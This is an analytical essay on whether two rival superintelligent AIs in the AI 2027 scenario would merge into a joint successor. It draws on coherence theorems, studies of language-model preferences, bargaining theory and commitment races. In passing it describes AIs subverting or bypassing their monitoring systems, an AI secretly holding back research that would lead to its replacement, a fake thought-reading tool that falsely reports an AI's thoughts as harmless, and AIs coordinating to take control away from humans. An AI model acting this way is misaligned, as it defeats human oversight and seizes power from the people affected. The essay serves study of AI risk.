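| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where anchovy belongs. Two evenings are equally likely. On one, someone offers them mushroom and then anchovy. They take the mushroom, and John vetoes the anchovy. On the other, someone offers them anchovy and then pepperoni. They take the anchovy, and David vetoes the pepperoni. On average, John gets 1.5 and David gets 2.

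They could instead sign a contract beforehand, in which John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. The first evening then ends with anchovy and the second with pepperoni. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom, so John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5. The contract also fills the gap in their preferences. Together they now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, and a single utility function can describe that ranking.

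If the second evening is three times as common as the first, the same contract hurts David, whose average falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell fix this by randomising the contract. When John and David sign it, they draw lots, and David gives up his veto only with a probability of one in three. They then eat anchovy as often as they did without a contract, and David's average rises to 2.75 while John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to sign contracts that turn it into a single utility maximiser. They present the argument as an intuitive sketch and admit some weak points, one of which is that John and David must expect the same offers. If they don't, there may be no probabilities that suit them both, though bets between them might make the deal work, much as in Critch's shifting weights.

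Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy, though people often write as if one did. The best-known candidate is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is that they have no gaps. It doesn't describe what happens to an agent whose preferences have gaps, so it can't show that such an agent loses anything. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the supposed theorem more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

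The two sides are partly talking about different things. John and David lose out because they judge each swap separately and veto it if it's worse for either of them at that moment. If they planned the whole evening in advance, they could avoid the loss by rejecting only those plans that are worse for both than some other plan. Their preferences would still have gaps, but if they kept to the plan, they would probably behave much like a pair that had signed the contract. It's not obvious how much the difference matters in practice.

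For Consensus-1, it is enough that two AIs would both gain by adopting one utility function and could hold each other to the deal, even if nothing forces them to adopt it. So even if Consensus-1 starts out as a committee of its parents, they may have reason to make it more unified. This assumes the contract is enforceable, which is the hard part. Also, an agent that acts as if it had a utility function needn't have one stored anywhere. The theorems describe the pattern of an agent's choices, and they don't imply that a rival could find a utility function inside the agent and extract it.

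### What language models prefer

Researchers have begun to measure whether the preferences of real AI systems are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick "A" whatever it stands for. For each model, they then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some randomness in the answers, and checked how well these utilities predicted the model's choices.

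The utilities fit larger models better. When the researchers picked three outcomes at random, a large model's preferences among them formed a cycle less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as an expected utility maximiser would. The team trained simple probes on the models' internal activity, and in larger models these predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This counts against the MRI comparison to some extent, since it suggests that a network can contain something like a utility in a form that outsiders can read. But predicting choices between short sentences falls far short of reading out what a model would do with a galaxy.

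When Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantity of a good, such as the number of lives saved, a chatbot's utility often rose with the logarithm of the quantity. Goals of that shape are easy to merge, because maximizing a weighted sum of them usually serves both goals instead of only one. However, these curves describe what chatbots say they prefer, and the team left out cases where the curve fitted badly. An AI that wants to keep growing, as Agent-4 does, may not value resources this way.

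They also found that as models get larger, their utilities become more alike, perhaps because they train on much of the same text. This similarity may not help two AIs merge their goals, because many of the outcomes the models compared are about "you". Two models can both put a high value on "You receive $500,000" and still have different goals, since each would rather get the money itself. The same could be true of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2.

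In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested how far this coherence goes. They reasoned that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the 2025 study and wrote six variations of each, three with less of whatever made it attractive and three with more, to form a seven-step "ladder". They checked the ladders with another model and kept 100. Each model they tested then chose between every step and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often it chose the ladder statement as that statement improved. A coherent model's curves should never go down.

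Across 16 versions of various models, only 59.5% of the curves passed. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, but they sometimes chose that step less often than the worse one when each was compared with something else. Larger models did not consistently do better. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning first raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Models did worst on personal freedom and religion, where people disagree, and best on protecting life and species.

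Most of the curves broadly rise, but this test fails a curve for a single small dip. It passes flat curves, so a model that always prefers the ladder statement, however weak, gets full marks. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning (80.1%), had notably flat curves, so the scores don't rank the models very well. The dips are harder to explain away, because the same models had ordered the steps correctly.

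*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether random noise could explain inconsistencies like these. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking and makes random mistakes. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time, since A and C are further apart than either pair. Every model broke this rule significantly on every dataset, in ways that a single ranking with independent random noise could not explain. Several rankings fit the choices better than one. Such a model resembles Agent-4, with its conflicting drives, more than an AI whose only goal is making paperclips, and it would have to decide which of its rankings to use before it could merge its goals with another AI's.

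Other results from 2026 are more favourable to a single utility function. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the 2025 procedure with seven newer models in four areas, including religion and policy. One ranking per model and area predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. However, the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", so preferences that look consistent on a questionnaire may not carry over to what a model does. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's economic choices are coherent separately from whether irrelevant features affect them. Within limits, its method recovers a model's attitude to risk from its choices. Two merging AIs would need to know each other's attitudes to risk, because these determine what a weighted sum of their utilities produces.

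A successor AI whose goal is to serve its parents would also have to judge their preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), models estimated how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, $10 should make up the difference in a swap. The models' answers didn't fit together in this way, and no single utility function could reproduce them. Consensus-1 would be far more capable, but present models can't yet judge even an ordinary shopper's preferences consistently, as "serve both of them" would require.

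These results are compatible, because a model can rank very different outcomes consistently and still contradict itself about similar ones. Predicting a chatbot's answers with 94% accuracy is impressive, but it's less reassuring for a merger, because the successor will also act on the remaining 6%, and a powerful optimiser may seek out those cases. These results don't show what a superintelligence would be like, but reasoning did make the models more coherent, which offers some support for Dai's view that minds able to examine and rewrite themselves would make their values more consistent.

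### Mixing choices, rewards and parameters

The closest thing to a merger in these studies is an experiment in which Mazeika and colleagues gave a model the pooled preferences of a group. They used a large language model to play American citizens with profiles drawn from census data. Six simulated citizens voted on each of 12,746 questions about which of two outcomes was better. The team then trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model to choose each outcome as often as the citizens had. On questions it hadn't seen, its agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

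If two AIs replaced the citizens, the same procedure would produce a crude blended successor without anyone extracting a utility function. But it pools votes, which don't measure how much a voter cares. In the earlier example, iron is better for clips and brass for tacks, but the paperclip AI always votes for clips and the thumbtack AI always votes for tacks. If their votes count for 60% and 40%, the successor learns to make clips from 60% of each metal. The AIs could get the same result without a successor by splitting each metal 60-40. A successor that accounted for how much each parent valued each unit of metal could make more of both products.

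Developers can also combine objectives through the *reward*, the score that training pushes a model to increase. A chatbot might get one score for being helpful and another for being harmless, and the developer trains it on a weighted sum of the two. This sum has the same problem of scales. It also only specifies what the training rewards, and the model may end up with different goals, as Agent-4 illustrates.

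Finally, people can merge the networks themselves. They can train two copies of one model, each for a different objective, and then average each parameter across the copies. This can produce a model that is fairly good at both objectives, and changing the proportions in the average shifts the balance between them. The method works because the copies started out identical and haven't moved far apart, so each parameter still does roughly the same job in both.

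Without that shared origin, averaging two networks' weights can destroy even a goal that both networks have. Suppose a small network has two internal units. The first counts clips, the second counts tacks, and the output is the first minus the second. Another network has the same units in the opposite order, so its output is the second minus the first. Both networks score every situation as clips minus tacks. Averaging their weights produces a network in which each unit responds half to clips and half to tacks, and the output multiplies each unit by the average of 1 and −1, which is 0. The merged network therefore gives every situation a score of zero.

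In simple cases, engineers can often reorder the units of two networks to match before averaging them. They can't do that if the networks have different designs, because the units don't correspond. AI 2027 lists merging among the advantages of a company staffed by AIs, but there it applies to hundreds of thousands of copies of one model, Agent-3, which is the easy case. Agent-5 is partly neural network and partly readable code, and its design may amount to a new paradigm. DeepCent once built on stolen parameters from Agent-2, an ancestor of Agent-4, but it then had to train its own models. Even if some of Agent-2 survived in DeepCent-2, Agent-4 had rewritten much of the American side. Nobody could average Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 parameter by parameter. They could have merged only by stating their goals well enough for a new AI to learn them, by pointing that AI at both systems, or by keeping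 both minds running inside it.

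## Why merge instead of fighting or dividing, and what could prevent it?

Merging two minds as different as Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 into one successor would be hard. They could have fought instead, or each taken part of the universe. AI 2027 gives one reason for their choice, that they didn't want to fight each other. This explains why they made a deal, but not why the deal was a merger. Wanting to avoid a fight also isn't always enough to prevent one, since many rivals have fought despite preferring not to.

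### Deals that beat war

Political scientists have studied the same question about states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, points out that war is wasteful even for the winner, because the two sides could have agreed on the same result beforehand and kept what the fighting destroyed. He then asks what prevents such an agreement.

Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI both want a prize worth 1. The paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the paperclip AI and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the thumbtack AI. Any deal that gives the paperclip AI between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both. In general, if *p* is one side's chance of winning and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are its own and its rival's costs, both sides prefer a deal to war when that side's share is between *p* − *c*₁ and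 *p* + *c*₂. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of deals that both sides would prefer.

Fearon assumes that the prize is divisible and that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. He also measures the losses from war relative to what the winner gains. If two AIs want whole galaxies, losing every factory on Earth would set them back only a few years, which AI 2027 counts as a tiny loss. For them, the main danger of war is that it might destroy them both or weaken them so much that humans regain control.

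The range also doesn't determine which deal they should make. Nash's solution gives each side the same gain over war, so the paperclip AI gets 0.6 and its rival gets 0.4. This split matches their odds of winning because war would reduce both sides' expected shares by the same amount. In the earlier example, where war destroyed half of the matter whoever won, the likelier winner expected to lose more from war, so the split was closer to even.

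### Why rational rivals fight anyway

Fearon finds three reasons why rational rivals might still go to war. They may have private information that they have reason to lie about, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stakes may be indivisible. A joint successor addresses some of these problems much better than others.

#### Private information

In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 or pay $20 each to fight for it. If both have an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both should prefer any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31. But if each is sure it would win, fighting is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

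Fearon argues that two fully rational parties with the same information wouldn't disagree about their chances of winning, so if they disagree, they must know different things. They could share what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength or hiding its plans. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and an army that few outsiders took seriously. It couldn't correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its boasts, and revealing its plan would have made winning harder.

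A joint successor doesn't remove this problem, because the parties have to settle its goals before it exists. They could, however, leave part of the deal open. In an online debate, one participant suggested that an AI with a secret advantage could ask its rival to build a successor that would give the first AI a larger share if an inspection confirmed the secret. Another replied that even admitting to a secret weapon might weaken it, and that the inspector would already have to control everything both sides owned, or one of them could cheat. The AIs would then, in effect, have to merge before they had finished negotiating the terms.

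#### Inability to commit

Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can convincingly promise not to. They can't rely on peace even if they agree about everything, including the odds of winning a duel.

The same happens when striking first gives an advantage. Say the paperclip AI wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if its rival does. It needs at least 0.6 of the prize to make peace as good as a surprise attack, and the thumbtack AI needs at least 0.4, so only a split of 0.6 to 0.4 satisfies both. If the advantage grows, so that the paperclip AI wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when its rival does, the two need at least 0.65 and 0.45. That adds up to more than the whole prize, so under any split at least one of them would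 do better by attacking.

Changes in relative strength can also lead to war. Suppose the paperclip AI's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will be 0.8 next year. The thumbtack AI can expect 0.3 from fighting today but only 0.1 from fighting next year, so by then its rival will have no reason to offer it much more than 0.1. The paperclip AI would promise it 0.35 forever to avoid a war now, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Even handing over everything at stake this year won't be enough if most of the value lies in the distant future. In that case, the thumbtack AI attacks now rather than accept a much worse deal later.

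DeepCent-2 may be falling further behind Agent-5 in AI 2027, because Agent-5 improves so quickly during 2028. If so, DeepCent-2 should have wanted a binding deal immediately, but Consensus-1 only appears in 2029. AI 2027 doesn't explain why Agent-5 kept the earlier pact while its advantage was growing.

A joint successor directly addresses this problem. Fearon observes that a rising state may want to give away the source of its new strength to avoid being attacked. When America replaces the chips that run Agent-5, Agent-5 loses the means to outgrow its rival and break the deal. The changeover itself is still risky for both AIs, so in the scenario they replace the chips in stages.

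#### Indivisible stakes

Fearon takes his third explanation, indivisible stakes, less seriously. Two princes can't both sit on the throne of Spain, but rivals can usually pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia dons have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem, not a separate cause of war. Both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds as a war to the war itself, so the difficulty must be that the loser won't hand over the prize.

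In Dai's example, two AIs each want at least 60% of the universe. This is a case of indivisible stakes, and a lottery before the merger would settle it.

### What each arrangement costs

War is only one alternative to merging. The table compares the others for two AIs in the position of Agent-5 and DeepCent-2.

| Arrangement | What it costs | What trust it needs |
|---|---|---|
| War | Losses on both sides, and a risk of mutual ruin | None |
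| Division | Some matter goes to the AI that can use it less well, and both keep paying for defence | Each must believe that the other won't grow stronger and attack |
| Division with continuing trade | The costs of defence, plus bargaining over every exchange and enforcing it | As for division, plus trust in each exchange |
| Lottery | Very little matter, but one AI loses everything | A draw that neither can rig, and a loser that can't back out |
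| Merger | Designing and checking the successor, with no way to correct a mistake later | Both must trust one design and one changeover, and nothing afterwards |

A lottery suits AIs with linear goals, but not an AI with diminishing returns. If an AI's utility grows with the square root of the matter it controls, a 60% chance of everything is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 36%.

An unenforced agreement can also make the weaker side more likely to lose. In another online exchange about AI cooperation, one participant imagined a war in which country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, at a cost of $1 trillion to each. They could save the money by letting a ten-sided die decide the outcome. But if B wins the roll and nothing binds A, A will invade anyway, so B's overall chance of being conquered rises from 0.9 to 0.99. B might instead surrender in return for compensation, but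 A could then take the compensation back.

Merging looks better the longer the two AIs expect to share the universe. Division and trade would require both to stay on guard for billions of years, in case either makes a discovery that upsets the balance of power. They would only have to check a merger once. The gains from specialisation are a weaker reason to merge, because easy trade can capture most of them without a merger.

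None of this gives the AIs a reason to blend their values. Fearon's argument is about enforcement, and a successor that enforces a division would remove the commitment problem just as well. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, three AIs choose this arrangement. A blended successor's main advantage is flexibility, since it could respond to discoveries that the treaty doesn't cover, but two rivals who have just avoided a war might well prefer explicit terms they can read.

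### Gatlen's objections

Gatlen, whose response to AI 2027 appeared in 2025, thinks Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 would have had good reason to cooperate but probably couldn't have managed it. If negotiation were frictionless, he thinks there is a 69.9% chance that DeepCent-2 would have enough leverage to make Agent-5 prefer a contract to competition, though he labels his numbers as intuition, so the decimal means little. A weaker AI can still do a lot of harm. It might get China to threaten American labs or bomb data centres, or persuade the world that both AIs should be shut down.

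He then lists four obstacles.

If Agent-5 is much more capable, DeepCent-2 can't tell whether it is being deceived about the successor's design and would want a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give. Gatlen compares this to the market for used cars, where buyers who can't spot a "lemon" offer less for every car.

AI 2027 addresses this obstacle by having the two sides design Consensus-1 and its hardware together and monitor its installation. The scenario describes both AIs as superintelligences by 2029, so the capability gap between them may have narrowed. Replacing chips in stages protects against a rival that stops halfway, but not against a design flaw that only Agent-5 understands. This seems to be the most serious of the four obstacles, and the scenario leaves it mostly unresolved.

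**Solving alignment.** Two AIs can't build a successor that serves them both unless they can control a new AI's goals. Gatlen doubts that even Agent-4 could do this alone in the month the scenario allows. He puts the chance that it aligns Agent-5 well enough at 7.4%, and the chance that it believes it has done so at 21.3%. If it isn't confident, he expects it to hold back its work on a replacement, and he gives a 58.2% chance that this or outright sabotage causes a delay of three months or more.

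In AI 2027, Agent-4 already holds back research that would lead to its replacement, but only until it can build a successor loyal to itself. In the race ending, 300,000 copies of it work at 60 times human speed, doing about 1.5 million researcher-years of work in a month. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the problem is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments to finish. By the time of the deal with DeepCent-2, Agent-5 has had more than a year to improve on the method, so Gatlen's figures for that single month apply more to Agent-5 than to the merger.

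A merger could fail if designing, checking and agreeing on a successor took so long that human overseers became suspicious or somebody built a more capable model first. In the scenario, the overseers are no threat by then. Agent-5 has subverted the system that monitors it, and both governments want the new AI, so the work can go on in public.

The scenario covers a third competitor in less detail. Gatlen thinks companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta would stay close behind OpenBrain, and he finds it inconsistent that DeepCent remains a rival while they drop out of the story. A third strong AI would also have to get a share, or the other two would have to stop it.

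Gatlen argues that integrating values would be hard because a model's values are fused with its whole architecture. He gives a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy, though he admits it isn't clear what that accuracy would mean. With so much uncertainty, the two AIs might prefer to fight.

A year is a long time for Agent-5, since in the scenario a century passes inside its collective in the first half of 2028. The scenario's box on coordination has a better answer, which is that the successor can follow a treaty instead of blending its parents' values. A treaty can list which galaxies each AI gets without anyone extracting the AIs' values. The difficulty of extracting values is therefore a much bigger obstacle to a successor that blends its parents' values than to one that enforces terms.

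#### The deletion lottery

Gatlen proposes an alternative, which he credits to Alek Westover. Suppose open conflict has a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. The two AIs could instead sign a contract that deletes DeepCent-2 with 80% probability and Agent-5 with 20%. Each AI would double its chance of ending up in control, and the ratio between their chances would stay four to one.

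In Fearon's terms, Agent-5 should accept any lottery that gives it more than a 40% chance of winning, and DeepCent-2 any that gives it more than 10%. If the two chances add up to 100%, Agent-5's could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Gatlen's numbers fall inside this range, but so do many others. Nash's solution would give Agent-5 a 65% chance and DeepCent-2 a 35% chance, so that both gain equally over fighting, because the weaker AI can threaten a ruin in which the stronger one would lose more. The lottery would avoid the work of combining values, but the AIs would still have to haggle over the odds.

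Gatlen admits that his lottery also has an enforcement problem. Someone has to make sure the losing AI is really gone without giving either side the means to delete the other early, and no stronger third party exists to run the draw. He concludes that trust and enforcement may make any form of cooperation prohibitively difficult, though he warns that he has little experience with verifiable contracts. His conclusion may be too pessimistic, since each side could hand over its resources in stages, as in AI 2027. But if the AIs can build a neutral machine that carries out the draw, that machine is already a successor bound by a treaty, and they could give it a less drastic treaty.

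### Bargaining as an obstacle

Some supporters of merging split the problem into *bargaining*, which is choosing a deal, and *enforcement*, which is making sure the parties keep to it. One of them has argued that enforcement will be fairly easy for AIs, but that bargaining won't be, because nobody has found a convincing way to choose a fair deal.

#### Bluffing

Fearon shows that talk alone doesn't help if a state can bluff without penalty. A state that would fight and a state that wouldn't both gain by claiming that they would, so the claim doesn't reveal which kind of state is making it. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German government had expected this and dismissed it in advance. Three days earlier, its foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in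 St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer wouldn't, such as mobilise its army, and that can start the war it is trying to avoid.

If AIs can inspect each other's code and factories, they don't have to prove their claims by making sacrifices. Whether inspection helps depends on whether it improves faster than deception, and greater intelligence could improve both. An AI has reason to misrepresent its goals as well as its strength. In Nash bargaining, an AI that seems more willing to gamble gets a larger share, so an AI that hates risk would want to hide that.

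#### Threats

It is also hard to tell bargaining from extortion. Suppose the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI each hold 50 units of matter and could leave each other alone. The thumbtack AI then builds a weapon that can destroy 30 of its rival's units, though it would gain nothing by firing it. If it can commit to firing unless it gets a deal, the outcome without a deal becomes 20 units for the paperclip AI and 50 for itself. Nash's bargaining solution splits the 30 units a deal would save equally, which leaves the paperclip AI with 35 and the thumbtack AI with 65, so the thumbtack AI gains 15 units without firing the weapon.

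In the online debate about merging, a supporter accepted that an AI able to destroy half of what its rival values would get more weight for its own goals in the merged AI. His opponent objected that this would reward an arms race. The supporter replied that the AIs needn't run the race, because they could work out how much each would lose by it and settle accordingly. The opponent still expected them to pretend to be stronger than they were.

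A fairer rule might ignore any harm that an AI would do only to win concessions. But the AIs would have to agree on which harms those are, and the same missile can be used for conquest, defence or blackmail. Merging "in proportion to strength" doesn't avoid this problem, since much of an AI's strength is its ability to do damage.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, caring about people weakens an AI's bargaining position. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose an all-out conflict, and shortly before negotiations begin they estimate their chance of a takeover at only 10%. They still get three quarters of space, because they know that Elara-3, which represents the United States, dreads the deaths a war would cause and doesn't like to gamble. In Fearon's model, a risk-neutral Elara-3 would accept these terms only if it thought war would be as bad as losing at least 65%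 of the universe. So a misaligned AI may get better terms from an AI that is loyal to humans than from one as ruthless as itself.

#### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) worried about threats of this kind several years before AI 2027, in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. The post considers agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents make threats whenever they expect to gain by it, and give in to credible threats whatever the history behind them. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins. Each agent therefore wants to commit itself before it learns what the other has committed to, and before it has had much time to think.

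A merger could fail if both AIs commit in advance to incompatible ideas of fairness. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early on to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into all-out war. The earlier example, in which only half of 100 units of matter can become thumbtacks, shows how this might happen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the paperclip AI about 67 units, and Nash's rule gives the thumbtack AI 50. If each has sworn to fight for the share it considers fair, they need about 117 units in total, but only 100 exist.

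*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even a superintelligence could make such a stupid commitment, because the pressure to commit early pushes it to do so before it has become wise. Costly fights are fairly rare among people, but they could be more common among AIs. Unlike people, an AI can bind itself by altering its own code, and it may care less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents. Kokotajlo called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and wasn't certain that the problem is a big one, but in 2020 he added that he thought it was among the most important things to think about.

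*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that an AI can protect itself by not simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The weaker claim that remains is that if two AIs' commitments overlap a little, the proposed solution keeps the overlap from causing a disaster. That would still be useful to the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, whose demands exceed the available matter by 17 units.

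Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are better placed than Kokotajlo's two AIs, because they meet early and can talk before either has committed itself to much. But Agent-5 is superintelligent for some months before the pact, and it could easily have predicted that a Chinese rival would want a share. AI 2027 doesn't mention a commitment race between them, although Kokotajlo, its lead author, had described the problem.

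### Will the ability to merge arrive suddenly?

One critic of the standard arguments for AI risk agrees that AIs will eventually coordinate well, but doesn't think they will be able to merge from the start. Present AIs can't merge with each other, and the critic expects the ability to coordinate to improve gradually and to differ from one AI to another. On this view, people will hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans, so nobody will face a perfectly united group of AIs while humans are still in charge. Even AIs that cooperate unusually well with each other might keep relying on laws and trade to deal with everyone else, since a legal system usually takes fewer resources than a war.

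One reply was that advanced AIs could still end up acting as a single agent even if they improve gradually, and that the weakness of current systems doesn't show what later ones will do. The critic answered that a gradual merger would at least be visible, so people could watch power concentrate, notice the harms before they became extreme, and pull back.

Even if the critic is right that AIs won't merge while people are in charge, Consensus-1 could still follow. In AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control, and the AIs don't make their pact until 2028. The humans lose to Agent-5 alone, and the later merger determines who shares the gains.

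The claim that people would see it coming is weaker. In the follow-up scenario, Deep-1 and Agent-4 form their partnership inside a Chinese company after Deep-1 has bypassed its monitoring system. This is the kind of intermediate step the critic expects, but nobody is in a position to react to it. A process that is gradual for the AIs can still be sudden for everyone else, especially if the AIs do a century of work in six months.

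### How language models bargain now

Researchers can already have language models negotiate with each other, but under much simpler conditions than those in AI 2027. The models follow instructions to earn points rather than pursuing goals of their own. In the experiments described here, nobody asked them to design a successor.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play the representatives of three groups and told each to earn as many points as it could for its side. In each game, one representative asked for a particular plan, a second (the proposer) chose which plan to put to a vote, and all three voted. If any of them voted no, every group got a fallback payoff. The game resembles a merger in that a plan needs everyone's consent.

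Two of the four available plans would have made everyone better off. The representative whose group was at risk of a loss asked for such a plan in all 60 games. Even so, the games produced only 6 mutually beneficial agreements, although the proposer could see the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three yes votes. Ali ran each game again with a copy of the proposer that also saw how many groups would gain from each plan. This raised the number to 31. The improvement is clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.8 to 58.5 percentage points.

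Choosing a plan at random would have produced a good one about half the time. The proposer therefore did much worse than chance without the extra information, and about as well as chance with it. The voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone. In each of the 83 offers that would have reduced one group's points, that group's representative voted no. The vetoes protected everyone from bad deals, but reaching a good deal still depended on the proposer suggesting one.

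Ali's earlier study used GPT-4.1 in 12 games with conflicting interests, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. A merger between two AIs also requires unanimity, since either can refuse. That should keep them from accepting a deal that is worse than the alternative, but if they are no better than these models at finding good offers, they could also miss most of the deals in Fearon's range.

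Time pressure also affects how quickly agents reach a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) has language models bargain over supply contracts when one side knows things the other doesn't. One extension, with 540 negotiations, removed the usual penalty for delay, though agents still had at most ten rounds and earned nothing if they failed to agree. They took significantly more rounds than agents who lost value by waiting, but the deals remained efficient.

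Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 are extremely patient, so they might also bargain for a long time. In the experiment, a late deal was worth as much as an early one, but DeepCent-2 might face a stronger opponent with every month of talks.

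## Would a merged successor keep the compromise?

If Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree on terms, build Consensus-1 and hand everything over to it, nothing outside Consensus-1 can then make it honour the deal. The compromise lasts only if Consensus-1 keeps the goals they gave it and pursuing those goals continues to divide the universe roughly as they expected. Consensus-1 could keep its goals and still divide the universe differently.

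### Why a successor would protect its goals

An agent judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has. If a paperclip AI considered becoming a thumbtack AI, it would foresee itself making tacks, which are worthless to it now, and decide against the change. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later counted goal preservation among the strategies that help with almost any final goal. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo adds that an agent might occasionally gain by changing its goals but would never want to change them back afterwards, so it has good reason to be careful.

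The same argument applies to a mixture of goals. The successor that gives the paperclip AI's square-root utility a weight of 0.6 and the thumbtack AI's a weight of 0.4 makes about 69 clips and 31 tacks from 100 units of matter. With weights of 0.5 each, it would make 50 of each. By its present weights, the first split scores 7.21 and the second 7.07, so it would keep those weights even if its parents weren't around to insist on it.

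Treaties between countries often fail because one side grows stronger or a new government dislikes the old terms. Consensus-1 has no rival, and once its parents are gone, nobody is left to reopen the deal. It can also store its goals as data, keep many copies and repair any that differ from the rest. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, dated October 2022 by Forethought) argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals almost perfectly, and that AI-run institutions could then pursue them competently for millions of years, perhaps trillions. This argument assumes that somebody sets up the institutions correctly, so it doesn't show that the compromise would survive mistakes in the setup.

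Kokotajlo and colleagues write that ideas spread and mutate within the Agent-4 collective, which goes through about a decade's worth of history in two months. In Agent-5's collective, institutions can rise and fall and new ideologies can form within half a year. If Consensus-1 also runs as a vast number of copies that talk to each other, it will have a history of its own, and its copies could come to disagree about what their goals mean, even if those goals were copied perfectly.

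Goal preservation also fails when both parents have linear goals with equal weights, because the successor then scores every split the same, including the one its parents wanted to preserve. It would have no reason to make or resist a change that left it caring only about clips, so a tiny saving in computing power would be enough to tip the decision.

Small changes could add up even in the square-root case. If the weight on clips slipped from 0.6 to 0.59, nearly two units of matter would move from clips to tacks, but the successor's score by its original weights would fall only about 0.02%. It might well accept that loss for a new design that uses matter 1% more efficiently. If thirty redesigns in a row each lowered the weight by 0.01, it would fall to 0.3, and the successor would make more than five times as many tacks as clips. A careful successor would foresee this and check every new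 design against its original goals instead of its latest ones.

### What the parents could get wrong

An agent that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain can still shut down Agent-4 when its staff become suspicious, and in the slowdown ending it does. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 can back out only until the changeover to Consensus-1 is far enough along. After that, a Consensus-1 with the wrong goals would defend them as firmly as it would the right ones.

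#### Hidden bias

One parent might also introduce a mistake on purpose. Agent-5 already has the skills for this, since in AI 2027 it builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts that is accurate in every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. It also leaves loopholes in the copies of itself that handle government secrets, so that useful secrets can reach the rest of the collective. DeepCent-2 might not spot such a trick, as Gatlen's objection about deception suggests.

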